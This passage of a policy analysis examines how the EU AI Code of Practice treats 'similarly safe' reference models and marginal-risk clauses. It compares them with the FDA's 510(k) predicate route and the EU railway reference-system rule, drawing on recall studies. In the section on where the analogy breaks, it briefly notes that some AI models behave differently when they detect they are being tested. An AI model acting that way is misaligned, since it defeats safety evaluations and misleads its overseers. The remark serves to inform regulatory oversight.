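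In July 2026, the AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with signatories, which instead compare a model with competitors' unsafe models. The argument for these clauses is that if a dangerous ability is already widely available, one more model with it adds little risk.

The AI Office would accept these clauses only in exceptional cases and with proper safeguards. Uuk's and CADE's accounts of the meeting do not describe what evidence or procedures would be enough, and neither mentions the rule on similarly safe models.

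A company that claims similar safety skips some of the testing but keeps its limit on acceptable risk, and its new model must be about as safe as one whose risks are acceptable. A company that invokes a marginal-risk clause may do all the testing and then accept a risk that it would normally reject. It is comparing its model with a competitor's model that is presumed to be unsafe.

A company cannot use a competitor's unsafe model as a safe reference model. It would usually know too little about the model, and there would be reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable. The appendix therefore gives a company no basis for lowering its standards because a rival has done so.

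Marginal-risk clauses can also let risk rise gradually as companies respond to each other's releases. Suppose company A releases a risky model and company B invokes its clause to release a slightly more capable one. If A has a similar clause, it can point to B's model to justify its next release. Each company can claim that it added little to the existing risk, while the risk from the best available models keeps growing. This is probably one reason to reserve the clauses for exceptional cases.

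A company could also try to combine the two rules. It might invoke a marginal-risk clause, put the model through a full assessment and record the risks as acceptable under its Framework. Once the AI Office has the report, the company might treat that model as a safe reference model. Later models of equal danger could then go without outside testing, and an exception made for one emergency would become the company's normal standard.

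The Code contains good safeguards against this. A model does not qualify as a safe reference model if there are other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable, and a company provides such grounds when it releases a model only because a rival behaved unsafely. Measure 4.1 also requires the company to justify how its criteria ensure that the risks are acceptable, and a rival's conduct alone is not enough justification. The AI Office could remove remaining doubt by stating that a model released under a marginal-risk clause cannot serve as a safe reference model for the risk concerned.

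## Evidence from medical devices and railways, which use similar comparisons

Because Model Reports are confidential, outsiders can't study how claims of similar safety turn out. American regulators have accepted comparable claims about medical devices since 1976, and researchers have traced the results through public records. European railways use a stricter comparison.

### How the 510(k) route works

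Most medical devices that need clearance in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The manufacturer usually doesn't need to run a clinical trial. High-risk devices are supposed to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medical device is equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. According to the FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), the two must have the same intended use. Any significant technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. The manufacturer applies at least 90 days before it plans to start selling the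 device, and can't sell it until the FDA agrees that the two are equivalent.

A predicate can be a device that the FDA cleared by the same route, or one on the market before 28 May 1976, when the law changed. Manufacturers of those older devices never had to show that the devices were safe or effective. The Code makes a similar exception for models from before 10 July 2025. The FDA can't accept a predicate that it has removed from the market, or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded, but a manufacturer's voluntary recall does not disqualify a device.

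According to *Expert*, Schmitt's (2023) article for the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), a committee of the Institute of Medicine reviewed the route at the FDA's request and concluded in 2011 that equivalence to a predicate is not enough to show that a device is safe and effective. The committee recommended replacing the route, though it did not claim that the devices already on the market were unsafe. It objected to the logic of the comparison because, if nobody tested the first device in a line for safety, even correct comparisons at every later step cannot show that the last device is safe.

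### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The predicates of DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, are unusually well documented. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA records to trace the implant back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 versions of the socket part.

The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were redoing these implants at a high rate. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010, the registry for England and Wales put the five-year rate of repeat surgery at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide the same year.

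Congress intended devices in this high-risk class to go through premarket approval. The law let the FDA accept comparisons temporarily, until it either moved a device type to a lower class or wrote rules requiring approval. At the end of 2012, 36 years after the law passed, the FDA was still accepting comparisons for 19 types of high-risk device. The FDA has required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips since 2016.

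*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) shows how common such chains are among surgical meshes. It traced the ancestry of all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. Only one mesh directly cited a device from before 1976, but 70% of the meshes with a known ancestry descended from such a device.

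Of the 74 meshes with a known ancestry, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for flaws in design or materials. Those three had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, long enough to become the ancestors of 24, 13 and 10 other devices. The study showed that flaws could spread to newer meshes through the chain of comparisons, but it did not establish that the newer meshes had the same flaws.

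Chains of AI models could grow much faster than chains of medical devices. The meshes were compared with earlier devices that were about 4.5 years old on average, so seven generations took roughly 30 years. OpenAI releases a leading model about every eight weeks. At that pace, a flaw that took three years to discover could pass through about 20 generations. Few leading models would count as similarly safe, but smaller ones are released even more often.

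### What happened to devices based on recalled ones

Two studies in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 examined whether a recalled predicate is a warning sign. One of them, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, led by Kushal Kadakia of Harvard Medical School, began with 156 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA uses Class I for recalls of devices that are likely to cause serious harm or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those (44.1%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

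That percentage describes devices that were themselves recalled, so it doesn't show how often manufacturers choose recalled predicates in general. The researchers also found that devices based on recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

The other study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), led by Alexander Everhart, used software to extract predicates from the public files of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% of the devices had undergone a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. Only 6.1% had cited a predicate with an ongoing recall. The 0.8% whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none (95%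 confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8).

Everhart's team also found fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was older, with a difference of 0.78 percentage points for each standard deviation of age. The effect was small, but it fits the idea that years of use reveal faults.

Neither study proves that the choice of predicate caused the later recalls. Some kinds of device are complicated and fail more often in every generation, and matching may not fully account for that. But a regulator doesn't need to know the cause before looking more closely at applications that cite a recalled device.

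### The defence of the route and the FDA's reforms

Eric Henry, who advises manufacturers at the law firm King & Spalding, told Schmitt that the studies were a warning to companies but did not discredit the route. Many recalls correct the device and make it safe again. A recall can also result from a change the manufacturer made after clearance, in which case a new device based on the original version may not have the fault.

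Herper (2023), in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, reports the FDA's reply that fewer than 150 recalls in five years should be compared with the more than 120,000 devices that have used the route. Serious recalls are rare overall, but the rate could still be much higher in a small group of devices that the FDA could easily identify.

Premarket approval does not prevent recalls either. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that the probability of a Class I recall within nine years was 0.9% for 510(k) devices and 5.8% for devices with premarket approval. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, so these figures don't show that comparisons are safer than trials. A later study of 193 devices with premarket approval, reported by RAPS, found that most features of the device and its premarket studies had no significant association with recalls. The study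 stressed monitoring after sale, which the Code still requires for similarly safe models.

In 2018, the FDA proposed naming devices it had cleared by comparison with old predicates, starting with those whose predicates were more than ten years old. It dropped the proposal after public comments. Age alone is a poor guide to safety, because an old implant may have a long record of safe use, while recent software may have better protection against cyberattack.

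The FDA instead drafted four recommendations in 2023. Manufacturers should prefer predicates that were cleared using well-established test methods, have performed as expected in use, have no unresolved safety problems, and have had no design-related recall. If no such predicate exists, the manufacturer should explain how the new device deals with the known problem. The recommendations would not be binding, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed them as "Under Construction".

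Joseph Ross of Yale points out in Medical Xpress (2023) that banning the use of recalled devices as predicates would require Congress to act. A 2012 bill to reform the route failed. The Code as written is already stricter, because a model can't serve as a reference if there are any reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

### The railway rule on reference systems

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 applies to significant changes to the railway system, such as a new kind of signalling. The company proposing the change can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised technical rules, by comparing the new system with a "reference system", or by estimating the risk directly.

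A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. It must have similar functions and interfaces to the new system and work under similar operating and environmental conditions. Equipment that has safely controlled a level crossing on a quiet rural line, for example, may not be a suitable reference for a crossing with fast trains every few minutes. If the new system differs from the reference, the company has to show that the new system is at least as safe or add protection to cover the difference.

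An independent assessment body then checks how the company carried out the process and whether the results are sound. The body needs accreditation or official recognition, but it can be a separate part of the same company if it is independent enough. The company may reject some of the body's conclusions if it documents why.

A change that isn't significant needs no such assessment, and the railway company itself decides whether a change is significant, much as a Signatory decides whether an upgrade is material. But the company must also count recent safety-related changes that it had judged insignificant, so several small changes can add up to a significant one. The Code has no express rule like this, and one would help limit the drift that can build up when each model is compared with the one before it.

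### The three systems compared

| | 510(k) route | Railway rule | Appendix 2 of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the claim | The FDA, before sale | An independent assessment body, before the change enters service | The company; the AI Office can review the claim once it has the report |
| Whether chains are allowed | Yes, with no limit on length | Not forbidden, but each reference must have proved safe in use | Unclear; the better reading is that they are not |
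| What happens when the reference fails | Devices already cleared can stay on sale, and a voluntarily recalled predicate remains usable | The system can't serve as a reference if it would no longer qualify for approval; there is no fixed deadline for rechecking earlier comparisons | The company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped |
| What is made public | A database of cleared devices, usually with a summary naming the predicate | The regulation does not require publication | Nothing about the comparison |

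An outside check before release would make weak claims under the Code less likely, but the ASR XL shows that such a check can miss gradual change. The FDA's task was to compare each new device with its predicates, not to measure how far the design had moved over five decades. A reviewer at the AI Office who reads one Model Report at a time could also miss change that builds up across models.

The Code's clearest advantage is its rule for a failed reference. If the FDA had a similar rule, the recall of a mesh would have forced manufacturers that had used it as a predicate to find another one or test their devices properly. The rule works only if someone knows which products relied on the failed one. Under the Code, the company knows this, and so does the AI Office if the reports are clear.

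The Code is weakest on publication. Kadakia, Everhart, and Zargar and Carr all relied on the FDA's public files, which have gaps. Zargar and Carr, for example, found no public summary for six of the 11 meshes with the most descendants. A researcher trying to repeat any of these studies for AI models could not identify even one similarly safe model and its reference model.

### Where the analogy breaks

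An AI model can do new things when given better prompts, more computing power or new tools, while a hip implant can't unless someone changes its design. A comparison between two models that was correct in March can therefore be wrong by June, even if neither model has changed. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which implants don't do.

General-purpose models also lack a fixed starting point for comparison. The 510(k) test starts from a device's intended use and the railway test from a system's operating conditions, but people use the same AI model to write letters and to look for flaws in software. Even for devices, a vague concept of "intended use" has caused problems. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reviews research showing that the FDA cleared significantly altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established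 ones. The FDA is now seeking comments on a competency-based approach to medical devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency has also made draft guidance on generative AI a top priority for fiscal year 2027, Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

Registries could detect the ASR XL's problems because repeat surgery is common enough to track, but disasters such as a biological attack are too rare to monitor this way.

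A standard like "proved in use" is also hard to meet when products change quickly. Healthcare Dive reports on a study of 950 AI medical devices, 60 of which had 182 recall events between them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so more than half came later. A leading AI model often has a successor long before a year is up, so its clean record is weak evidence of safety. The study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), suggests making clearances lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Medical AI is usually much narrower than a general-purpose model, but a claim that a model is similarly safe could expire in the same way.

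Comparisons are safer for AI models in some ways. Many models that qualify under Appendix 2 will be clearly weaker than their reference. A developer that hosts its own model can also restrict or withdraw it for every user within hours, whereas patients with a faulty hip may need another operation. Six months therefore looks generous for a hosted model, but it offers little protection for a model whose weights are already public, because the developer can't take back the copies.
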